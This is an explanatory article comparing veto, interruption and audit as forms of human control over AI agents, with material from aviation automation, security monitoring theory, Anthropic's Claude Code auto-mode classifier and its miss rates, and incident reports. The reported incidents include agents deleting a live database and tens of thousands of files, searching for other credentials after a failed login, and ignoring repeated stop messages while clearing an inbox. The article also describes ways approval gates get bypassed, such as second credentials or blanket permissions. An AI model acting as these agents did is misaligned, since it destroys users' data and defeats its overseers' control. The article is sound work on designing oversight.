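# Veto, interruption and after-the-fact audit: what each guarantees about human authority over AI agents

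## What are the three ways a person can have authority over an agent's action?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can run a command on a server, send a message, change a file or make a payment, and then choose its next step from the result. A person can have authority over an agent's action before it takes effect (veto), while it is under way (interruption) or after it is over (audit). The term "human oversight" covers all three, but they give people very different amounts of control. Someone with only an audit would learn that an agent had deleted a database after the fact, when a veto could have prevented the deletion.

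### What happens when an agent acts

A language model by itself produces only text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, distinguishes the model from the harness and the environment. The harness is the software around the model that manages its permissions and passes on its requests. The environment is the databases, accounts or machines where the changes take place. The authority to act comes from the person or institution that delegates the job, who is outside all three.

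A tool call is a request from the model to a tool. It names an operation and gives the details, for instance "delete" and the name of a database. Because the call has a fixed form, the service that receives it can check who is calling, test whether the request is valid and record it. People therefore usually approve, block or log an agent's actions at the level of the tool call. Some agents instead operate a screen through its pixels, as a person would. Zhu and Cai think such an agent's work may be harder to verify than that of a narrow coding agent whose every change appears in a version history.

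A tool call is only a request. People who ask for authority over an agent care about the call's effect, which is the change it makes in the world.

### One deletion in five moments

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old test data. The agent mistakes the live customer database for a leftover copy and starts deleting it.

The proposal stage is when the model has written the tool call and the harness has received it, but the database is still intact. The start is when the harness sends the call on and the database service begins to carry it out. The effect occurs when the records are gone. Discovery comes when someone responsible learns what happened, perhaps seconds later from an alarm or days later from a customer. Repair is whatever the company does next, such as loading last night's backup, re-entering the day's orders by hand and apologising to the customers it cannot help.

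The gaps between these moments vary a great deal, and discovery may never come. A single command may wipe a database so quickly that its start and effect are practically simultaneous. An agent that deletes customer records one at a time, with a separate tool call for each, might need an hour, and each deletion has its own start and effect within that hour.

### Three promises

A veto is the power to refuse an action after an agent proposes it and before it has any effect. It guarantees that nothing happens unless the person allows it. A gate holds the action until the person decides, and this waiting matters as much as the power to refuse. If the manager who must approve a database deletion is at lunch, the database is not deleted. A slow decision only delays the action.

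Interruption is the power to stop an action, or a run of actions, after it has begun but before it is done. It works only if the person can notice the action, decide to stop it and get the stop through before the effect arrives. If an agent deletes the customer database while the manager is at lunch, the manager loses the database. Interruption can also partly work. If the deletion takes an hour and someone halts it after twenty minutes, they save only the records the agent has not yet reached.

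Audit begins after an action has taken effect. It guarantees that a person will find out what happened and can seek repair, but not that repair will succeed, since a review restores nothing by itself and some effects cannot be undone. Where repair is possible, a good record can be very valuable. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of flash crashes, in which high-frequency trading algorithms caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes. No one could have approved those trades one by one, but Shneiderman notes that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage afterwards.

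A company can hold all three powers over the same deletion, and a careful one would, but none of them can fully replace another. Even a complete log doesn't give the manager a chance to refuse the deletion. If the manager approves it and something goes wrong, the approval step doesn't help anyone find out what happened.

The "I" in each promise is the person who delegated the job, or someone acting for that person. The customers whose records vanished did not delegate the job and do not operate the agent. A company can keep its promise of audit without telling them anything. Zhu and Cai argue that people in this position need separate channels for notice, for contesting what was done and for remedy.

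### The older scale

These distinctions are much older than language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms when a computer does part of the work. Their research led to a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything without the computer's help, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. The wording usually quoted comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), and Shneiderman reprints it. The kind of authority the person has changes in the middle of the scale.

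| Level | What the computer does | If the person stays silent | What the person holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | Nothing happens | A veto |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | The action goes ahead when the time runs out | A refusal with a deadline |
| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | The action has already happened | An audit that begins with a notice |
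| 8 | "informs the human only if asked" | The action has already happened and no notice comes | An audit for whoever thinks to ask |

The 2003 human factors design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists the same levels in the same order, in slightly plainer words.

The definition of level 6 uses the word "veto", but it gives a person less authority than the veto defined above. The action waits for a fixed time, then goes ahead unless the person has refused. A refusal within that time prevents any effect on the database. But the person has to act quickly, as with a stop button, so their authority depends on whether the time allowed is long enough.

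The step from level 7 to level 8 matters even though the action is over before the person hears of it at both levels. At level 7 the person is always told, while at level 8 discovery depends on someone suspecting a problem. In the deletion example, that could be the difference between learning of the deletion from a message at 14:03 and learning of it from the angry customer on Monday.

No level of the scale describes a person who halts an action halfway, because the veto at level 6 ends before execution and the report at level 7 comes after it. Sheridan covered interruption elsewhere, in an account of what a human supervisor of automation does. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) lists the roles in that account as planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Interruption belongs to the intervening role, and it depends on monitoring because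 people cannot stop what they have not noticed.

Shneiderman objects that a single scale from human control to computer control leads designers to think that more of one must mean less of the other, when a good design can offer a great deal of both. Sheridan also remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Shneiderman's objection is a fair criticism of the scale as a whole, but it hardly affects levels 5 to 8, which specify who must act and when, not how capable the machine is. Parasuraman and colleagues had already made the scale more flexible by splitting automation into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. The company's agent could search for old data and sort it with no human involvement but still need approval before every deletion, so it makes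 more sense to assign a level to each action than to the agent as a whole.

### Consent and exception

Aviation researchers call the two sides of this divide management by consent and management by exception. In the first, the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees. In the second, it can start actions on its own, and the pilot steps in only when something looks wrong.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) analyses people who supervise automated weapons. In its model, the human has the final word under both arrangements, which differ only in whether the person must act for the engagement to proceed or act to abort it. This difference matters little when the person is attentive and has enough time, but it determines the outcome when they are busy, tired or in another room, because it sets what happens if nobody responds.

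*Automation Management Strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. The shift for less critical tasks is easy to defend, but the other two are harder to defend because a pilot under pressure is also badly placed to notice an action that needs stopping.

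*Teammates Instead of Tools* reports something similar from an experiment in which people worked with drones to identify targets. In one condition, the operator had to consent to the drone's choice; in another, the operator could only veto it. Performance was better and stress was lower in these two conditions than in the less automated ones, but stress was slightly higher with the veto than with consent. One participant wrote, "I did not like the drone making the choices for me," and added that they would prefer to confirm first.

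A more familiar vocabulary places people in, on or out of "the loop". *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, defines these three roles. A person in the loop must confirm before the system can complete any task, which is a veto. A person on the loop supervises a system that runs by itself and can override or correct it, which is interruption with some repair. A person out of the loop decides only whether to use the system and perhaps how to set it up, so they can at most audit any single action.

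### A button is not yet a promise

All of these schemes specify who presses what, and when. Such an arrangement can be set up exactly as specified while a promise about what will happen as a result is false. Zhu and Cai consider it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

An approval gate can work as built and still not give the manager control over the deletion. The approval screen might read "run cleanup script" and leave out which database the script will delete, so the manager approves the deletion without knowing it. Or the agent might hold a second set of credentials that gives it access to the database without going through the gate, so the manager is never asked. The other two mechanisms can also fail unnoticed. A stop button may halt the agent while the database service continues to run a command it has already accepted. A log may record the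 deletion accurately but be stored on the server that the agent has just wiped.

People can fail to interrupt an automated system even when they have the means to do so. Olson describes the crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. During the approach, the copilot accidentally switched on the go-around mode, which makes the autopilot climb. The pilots kept trying to land, but the autopilot counteracted them through the aircraft's pitch trim, and the design of the time did not let them override it by pushing against the controls. They could have stopped this by switching the autopilot off, but they did not realize they had to. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

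Olson calls this general problem the responsibility-authority double bind, in which the operator is responsible for the system but lacks the power to take every control action that this may require. The machine may physically block the pilot, as when flight software prevents the aircraft from exceeding a speed limit. Its reasoning may be too complex for the pilot to judge, which makes the power to overrule it hard to use. Or the pilot may be unable to reprogram it in time. Olson cites a study of pilots of highly automated aircraft in which more than 75 percent of the reported problems with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, and the rest concerned taking manual control.

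Consent can fail too, even when the machine waits for it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Each scenario contained a conflict, in which either the clearance included incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots could reject what the machine proposed, but they often did not detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let it through. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the clearance, and they were most likely to miss such a fault when the automation did more than they expected.

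The promise that "nothing happens unless I allow it" literally held in those cockpits, because a pilot had allowed everything that happened. But the pilots misunderstood what they were allowing. For the promise to be worth anything, "it" has to mean the action's effect, and the person has to know enough about that effect to be able to refuse it.

Extra time does not reliably lead people to overturn a system's errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants used an automated recognition system to help judge whether faces matched, but gave the final answer themselves. When the system was wrong, most of them failed to overturn it. Their accuracy fell by 44.4 percent under high time pressure and by 31.1 percent under low pressure. The system made only two errors in each condition, so the difference between those figures may be noise, but the failure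 to overturn errors appeared at every level of time pressure.

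## What does approval before an action guarantee?

Approval before an action guarantees that the action won't happen unless someone allows it, provided that five conditions hold. If any of them fails, the manager may still see the approval screen and press a button, but that choice no longer determines what happens to the database.

### Five conditions for a real veto

Requiring approval guarantees a veto over an action only if every way the agent could achieve the same effect also requires approval. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation. If the company's deletion tool asks the manager first, but the agent can also run general commands on the database server, the agent can still delete data without the manager's approval. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows how hard the requirement is to meet, using the example of a rule that bars a program from sending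 messages once it has read a file. The rule works only if its author has identified every way the program can send a message, and Schneider warns that some of them may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

Agents sometimes try another method when the expected one is blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, failed to log in to a service partway through a task and began searching for other credentials instead of asking the user. Anthropic attributes this and the other incidents it logged to the model taking initiative that the user did not intend, so an approval gate can need protection against workarounds even when nobody is attacking it.

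The gate must also be enforced outside the agent's own instructions. A model will usually follow a prompt such as "Ask me before you delete anything", but nothing blocks the call when it doesn't. A user of the agent program OpenClaw found this when an agent told to ask first began deleting email. With a real gate, the harness or the database service blocks the call until approval arrives, whatever text the model produces. Schneider adds that the monitored program must not be able to write to the monitor's rules or records. For the same reason, Claude Code by default prohibits the agent from changing its own permission settings.

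An approval system must treat silence as refusal. Waiting for an answer causes problems of its own, but it doesn't let an unapproved action through. If overnight jobs keep stalling at the approval screen, an engineer might set each request to count as approved after ten minutes. A request to delete a database that arrives at 12:05, while the manager is at lunch, would then go ahead at 12:15 without an answer. This arrangement is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it is often added for convenience. Claude Code's auto mode, in which software takes over most approvals, handles silence more strictly. It stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running in the background and has no way to ask, it ends the process.

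The action that runs has to be the one the person approved. Olson gives an example from the Boeing 757. A pilot who enters a new landing runway thinks of it as one change, but the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. Its designers assumed that a new runway usually means an approach from the opposite direction, which needs a new descent plan. When the new runway is a parallel one next to the original, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to respect the old limits. Pilots often fail to notice the deletion and miss an assigned altitude.

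Anthropic reports that when a user told a coding agent to "cancel my job", the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to a colleague. An approval therefore needs to cover only the exact call, including its target, and to lapse if anything changes before the call runs. It also needs to cover any code the call will run. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, auto mode's instructions call for judging the script's contents as well as the command that starts it. People who approve a whole task at once give up most of this precision.

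Finally, nothing can be allowed to take effect before the gate. An agent might upload the customer list to an outside service to look for duplicates and then ask the manager for permission to delete them. The manager can still refuse the deletion, but the customers' details have already left the company. Preparatory steps are easy to overlook because they seem to be part of thinking about the action. Claude Code lets its agent read and search files without approval, on the grounds that they change nothing. That is reasonable as long as a later gate covers disclosure, as in Schneider's example rule, which allows reading but forbids any sending afterwards.

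A check can prevent an action only if it runs before the action. When Claude Code hands part of a job to a second agent, one check runs at the handover and can block the handover. Another check covers the second agent's whole history when the work comes back, but it can only attach a warning. This later check is an audit, because any unwanted action that got past the checks during the work has already had its effect.

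Engineers can test all five conditions without a person at the approval screen. They can copy the database, have the agent propose a deletion, leave the request unanswered for a day and check whether the copy is intact.

### What refusal can and cannot enforce

Even an approval gate that meets every condition can enforce only certain kinds of rules. Schneider worked out this limit for mechanisms that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. So does an approval gate, which receives one proposed step at a time and either allows or stops it.

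Schneider treats each run of a program as a sequence of steps. Write P(σ) for "the run σ is acceptable". For a monitor to be able to enforce a policy, the policy has to meet three requirements:

- The monitor can judge each run on its own. A system complies if P(σ) is true for every run σ that the system can produce.
- A bad beginning stays bad. If P(τ) is false for a partial run τ, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. The monitor cannot see the future and the program might stop right after τ, so it cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will put it right.
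- Every bad run goes bad at a definite point. If P(σ) is false, there is some number i such that the first i steps of σ are already unacceptable. Otherwise the monitor would never have a moment at which to act.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets all three a safety property, a rule of the form "this bad thing never happens". Schneider showed that no monitor of this type can enforce any other kind of policy. "The agent never deletes the live database without approval" is a safety property, because a violation happens at an identifiable step and no later step can undo the fact that it happened.

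Schneider's example of an online sale shows a limit on what a monitor can enforce. Once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver. The seller can stop acting, and the monitor can never determine at any step that delivery will not come. A monitor that sees only one run also cannot enforce rules about information flow, because whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.

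The converse of the theorem is false, because there are safety properties that no monitor can enforce. To enforce a property, a monitor must be able to control the event that would violate it as well as observe it. For example, no monitor can enforce "No user waits more than 60 seconds for access". The violation occurs at a definite moment, but time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. If the limit were 60 program steps, the monitor could enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

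For the manager, this means a veto can guarantee that the agent does not delete the live database, but not that it deletes the old test data, runs tonight's backup or refunds a customer, because refusing an action only removes possible runs. A gate that refused everything would satisfy every safety property and make the agent useless. The theory also implies that gates can be combined. If two stand in series, only actions that both allow get through, so a company can place an automatic check in front of a human one without weakening either.

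Schneider's monitor decides only from the steps it has seen, but a human reviewer can draw on other knowledge. A manager may know that the accounts department still uses "archive_2", or may read a script and predict what it will do. Schneider left open how much power such knowledge gives. Monitors that can suppress single steps or insert new ones can also enforce some policies beyond the safety properties. A manager who can order the backup to run has this sort of power, but it is a power to give orders, which a veto does not include.

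### A sound gate and a poor decision

An approval step can work as designed even when the person using it decides badly. In Olson and Sarter's experiment, Boeing 757 pilots could refuse approval but often failed to stop the conflicts planted in their scenarios.

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, sort such conflicts by where they arise. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight, or it may be impossible, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an undesirable way. Pilots missed implementation conflicts most often. Anyone approving an agent's action can miss the same kind of problem, because the request may be sensible while the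 tool call also does something they would not want.

According to Olson and Sarter, pilots check the instruments where they expect to see a change, but they had trouble predicting what the automation would do, so they had no reason to look where the surprise was. The displays also gave them little help. Olson cites a simulator finding that nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A log of their actions would have shown a proper check, since they had opened the right page.

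When a system loaded air traffic control's instructions into the flight computer automatically, pilots knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice that an instruction to "descend" gave a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, some responded late or tried to troubleshoot the autopilot, which they presumed was faulty. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to catch the automation's inappropriate behaviour. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to replace it.

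Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also found that trust affected detection. Pilots with high trust in air traffic control did worse, perhaps because they saw little need to check its instructions. But pilots with low trust in the automation also tended to have poor detection. Their scepticism evidently did not make them check better, so warning people that an agent makes mistakes may not be enough to fix approvals.

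The participants were professionals in a simulator, and they met a conflict in every scenario. Someone who approves an agent's actions all day may go for hours without seeing a bad one, and so has even less reason than they did to expect one.

In everyday use, Claude Code's users accept 93 percent of its permission prompts. Anthropic presents this figure in a discussion of approval fatigue, in which people who approve many prompts stop paying close attention. Fatigue is plausible, but a high acceptance rate does not show it, because a careful person would also accept most prompts if most of what the agent proposed was fine.

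Suppose Claude Code shows 1,000 prompts, and 50 of them propose something the user would not want. A careful user refuses all 50, plus 20 harmless ones because they would rather do those steps differently. A careless user refuses 70 at random, which stops only three or four of the 50. Both users accept 93 percent of the prompts. They differ in the share of unwanted actions they refuse, which can be measured only if someone knows which actions were unwanted. Olson and Sarter knew because they had planted the conflicts. Anthropic's 93 percent has no such breakdown, so it could result from good review, no review or anything in between.

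Approvals demand a lot of the person giving them, which is a better reason to worry about them than the 93 percent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that this person is usually also trying to get the job done. At each prompt, they have to judge the step as an expert would, foresee its side effects, keep track of the agent's plan and remember what the agent has already done. The paper cites research in which experienced developers coped by taking shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

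Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that long use of agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. Some of their evidence comes from studies of other activities, including one of brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, and is less direct than the evidence on shortcuts. If they are right, though, people would make worse veto decisions over the years even if the approval step didn't change.

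### A person, a rule or a program at the gate

A person can decide on each action separately, set a standing rule for a whole class of actions, or let software decide on their behalf. Most real systems combine the three. Claude Code is a useful example because Anthropic has described how it divides decisions among them.

Asking a person to approve each action brings in knowledge that nobody has written down. A manager may remember, for example, that the "test" database has held real orders since last month's emergency. But an agent can generate requests faster than anyone can consider them. Individual approval therefore makes most sense for a few actions with serious effects, where each request is unusual enough for the person to stop and think.

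A standing rule is a decision that someone makes once, at an earlier and calmer moment, and the harness applies every time. For example, a rule may allow the agent to run code formatters or forbid it from ever touching the live database. A standing prohibition works as a veto even when nobody is monitoring the agent. A standing permission gives up the veto over the actions it covers, because nobody will consider them individually before they happen. The person who set the rule can then rely only on interruption or audit for those actions.

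A permission can cover more than the user who granted it intended. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had set blanket rules for convenience, such as one allowing any shell command. When a user switches to auto mode, the software suspends the blanket rules it recognizes, because they would let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the new check. Narrow rules stay in force. Anthropic admits that its list of risky permissions is bound to be incomplete.

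Auto mode puts software in the approver's place. Reading and searching files need no check, and neither do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control. For everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, a language model acting as a classifier decides whether to allow the call before it runs. The default policy has more than twenty prohibitions, including bans on mass deletion, disabling logs and deploying to live systems.

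The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter allows or blocks the call, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the same model reconsiders the call, this time reasoning at length. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes the results of earlier calls because they may contain hostile instructions. Without this information, if the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

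Anthropic tested the classifier on real calls from its own employees, on real cases where the agent had overstepped, and on artificial attempts to send private data out.

| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions let through (of 52) | Artificial data leaks let through (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

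The second stage makes the system bearable to use by cutting wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000. But it also raises the share of overeager actions that get through from 6.6 to 17 percent.

The 0.4 percent figure is based on 10,000 calls, so its margin of error is only about 0.1 percentage points. The 17 percent figure is much less precise because it represents about nine of just 52 actions, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 percent. The 52 actions were also not a random sample. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier could do better or worse on those. The tests also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have overtaken, so the figures describe only that version of the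 product.

Even so, a miss rate of this size means that auto mode cannot guarantee that nothing happens without permission. If an agent proposes five dangerous actions over a month and each independently has a 17 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one takes effect is about 60 percent. Auto mode is still valuable, because a person who relies on it can expect it to stop most dangerous actions.

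In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission for a forced overwrite of the shared history, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

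Anthropic also tried hiding the user's messages from the classifier. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Whether an action is acceptable depends partly on what the user wants, which a program acting on the user's behalf has to guess.

Whether auto mode is an improvement depends on what it replaces. Some developers switch off permission prompts, which would have let all 52 actions through. For someone who reads every prompt carefully, Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" and does not recommend it as a substitute for careful human review of critical infrastructure. Most people probably fall somewhere between the two, but we can't tell where without the missing number behind the 93 percent. We can't get that number from the 52 cases, because some were included because a person had caught them.

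### Setting the boundaries in advance

Some philosophers think that with highly autonomous agents, people have to make the most important decisions before the agent starts work. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reacting to an agent's actions has a structural limit. Approving every step removes the autonomy that was the reason for using an agent, while a person who reviews only overall patterns learns about a harm only after it has built up.

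Their main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines a series of meetings, each for a reasonable cause: the slot was taken or the topic was minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them, and the leader would be appalled to find that they had gone without supervision. Requiring approval for each action would not have prevented this, because the leader would have found each refusal sensible and approved it.

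Baum and colleagues therefore want the person to set out a "normative agenda". It states the purposes of the job, what the agent may and may not do, and the wider commitments that should guide it in cases the rules don't cover, such as the duty to supervise students. It also lists when the agent must return a decision to the person, for instance when it is uncertain, the situation is new or its actions start to drift in one direction. Approval and interruption remain in use, but the agenda determines when. After each period of work, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

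Some parts of such an agenda can be enforced as strictly as a veto. "Decline no more than two student requests a week without asking me" is a safety property in Schneider's sense, and a gate that counts refusals can enforce it. Blocking actions cannot achieve an aim like "Make sure the students are well supervised", which is not a safety property. For such aims, the person relies on the model's disposition to follow them, which is a much weaker assurance. Baum and colleagues accept that an agenda is only a statement of intent if no mechanism makes the agent respond to it.

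The obvious objection is that nobody can foresee every case. Mitchell and colleagues make this point about testing. Because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, no one can list everything an agent might do or every way it might fail. Baum and colleagues add a philosophical reason, which is that a consideration that counts for an action in one situation can count against it in another. For example, the research leader may allow the agent to turn down unsolicited requests from journalists, and that works until a long-standing collaborator writes in as a journalist. Baum and colleagues doubt that a more detailed rule would have dealt with this in advance.

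They answer that the agenda can be incomplete, as long as it makes explicit what the person can already put into words and is easy to revise when inspection turns up something the person missed. This is convincing for the declined meetings, because the leader can notice the pattern after a week, apologise and change the agenda. It is much less convincing when the first unforeseen case does serious and permanent damage, since a revision protects only against the next one. Preventing the damage then depends on the instruction to hand back new or uncertain cases, and on the agent or a monitor recognizing that a case is new. This can fail, as it did in auto mode's misses, where the classifier detected the danger but let the action through because it treated the user as having already agreed.

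Allowing the agent to do only what the agenda permits handles unforeseen cases better than listing prohibitions, because an action nobody thought of stays blocked until someone considers it. But this brings back the stream of requests that the agenda was supposed to reduce. Granting broader permissions reduces the requests again, but also allows more unforeseen actions.

Baum and colleagues concede that a documented agenda and regular inspections could merely look like control, and that nothing in their framework rules this out. They hold that the person who set the agenda must answer for harm within their role even when they did nothing wrong, because they had the chance to take precautions. An injured party can then demand an explanation from that person, though this does not settle who must pay. They conclude that high-risk deployments should wait until technology can make an agent follow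 an agenda that people can inspect and revise.

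## When can a person stop an action that has already begun?

A person can stop an action that has already begun only if they finish responding before it takes effect. The action continues while they decide, so their chances depend on how quickly it proceeds as well as how quickly they respond.

### The response-time condition

Suppose the agent has started to delete the customer database and the manager wants to prevent it. The manager has to notice that something is wrong and decide to stop it. The stop then has to travel from their phone or keyboard to whatever is carrying out the deletion. Finally, it has to take hold there, which may not be immediate, because many programs finish their current step before they check for new orders. Interruption works if:

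time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to arrive + time for it to take hold < time to effect

The left side is the response time, R. The time to effect runs from the start of the action to when its effect occurs. The parts of R happen one after another, so R is their sum, and a fast part cannot make up for a long wait in another. A manager who checks on the agent every ten minutes will take five minutes on average just to notice a problem, however good the stop button is.

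A fast average response doesn't guarantee that a person can stop an action in time. If a deletion takes a minute, and the manager usually responds in 20 seconds but is on the phone one time in ten, then interruption fails one time in ten. There is no upper limit on how long a distracted person may take to respond. A person watching an agent may therefore be very likely to stop it, but doesn't have the guarantee that a gate provides.

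Some laws require a stop button, but a button only shortens the time between the decision to stop and the system receiving the command. Software can shorten the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to stop, for instance by halting a run when it exceeds a set number of deletions. A designer can also add a delay before an action takes effect, which leaves more time to stop it.

### One call or many

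A person can stop a single tool call only before it finishes. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* describes how a coding agent deleted the live database and volume-level backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The agent sent one request to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider, and the deletion took nine seconds. Someone already watching the screen might have had just enough time to read the command and reach for the keyboard. But Railway was carrying out the deletion, so stopping only the agent would probably have made no difference.

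A person can still prevent part of a run of many small actions by stopping it partway. If the run has N effects spread evenly over D seconds, a person who responds after R seconds prevents all but N × R/D of them.

A case from September 2026 shows how quickly losses can mount. A developer had given Claude Code a series of repair jobs on software for analysing stock options. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing fixes without touching the working files. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent found the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files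 it reached there.

The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live project files. The run took 103 seconds, so at a constant rate the script was deleting about 468 live files a second.

| Response time | Live files already gone | Live files saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | about 2,300 | about 45,900 |
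| 10 seconds | about 4,700 | about 43,500 |
| 30 seconds | about 14,000 | about 34,200 |
| 60 seconds | about 28,100 | about 20,100 |
| 103 seconds or more | 48,218 | none |

Thirty seconds would be a good response from someone who was not expecting trouble, but the developer would still have lost about 14,000 files. That figure assumes that the script deleted live files and mirror files in an even mixture. The loss after 30 seconds would have been about 8,800 live files if the script had deleted the mirror's own files first, or about 16,200 if it had started with the live files.

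Automatic monitoring would have helped, though less than one might hope. If someone had known that the mirror held 7,332 files of its own, they could have set the script to halt at the 7,333rd deletion. If mirror and live files were evenly mixed in the order of deletion, the limit would have taken effect after about 14 seconds, when about 6,400 live files were already gone. Such a limit removes the time needed to decide, but it cannot take effect until there is evidence that something is wrong.

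Antipov reports that the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but only after the script had finished.

The case rests on one developer's account in a Reddit post that had disappeared by the time TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported it on 25 September. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) suggests the post probably came down because it included a photograph of a screen. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. Whether or not the account is accurate, a script that deletes several hundred files a second is not unusual, and it leaves a person very little time to stop it.

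A person can stop a slow action only if they know it needs stopping. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on a Google developer forum, Saw_Moe shared an agent's admission that a mistaken command had deleted a web application's whole folder. The command had been running for more than 16 minutes. This is the agent's own account, and the files may have been deleted early in that time. But a person needs far less than 16 minutes to press a key, so if the account is right, most likely nobody noticed the mistake in time.

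### Stop messages that did not stop anything

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, even though she had told it to ask first. Yue was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sending it messages from her phone. After it worked well on a small "toy" inbox, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real one. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced her posts, quotes the rest of the instruction: "don't action until I tell you to."

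Yue's real inbox was much larger than the test inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, which has to hold both the user's instructions and the emails it reads. When the window fills up, the agent's software condenses the older text, a step called compaction. Yue said that her instruction to wait got lost in that step, though the agent kept the task of clearing the inbox.

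Yue's screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to clear the inbox, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue wrote afterwards that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she ended the run there by killing all the relevant processes.

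Yue reacted quickly, and by 6:01 she had noticed the problem and decided to stop it. But her messages had no effect for at least two more minutes, and the agent kept clearing her inbox until she reached the computer. If she could have stopped the run from her phone at 6:01, she would have saved everything the agent removed after that.

The mail was probably recoverable. One of the commands in the screenshot includes the word "trash", and the searches are Gmail searches. Gmail normally keeps messages in its trash folder for 30 days before permanently deleting them. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent wrote in its apology that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Archived messages stay in the account. The reports don't establish whether Yue got everything back. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026)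 records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

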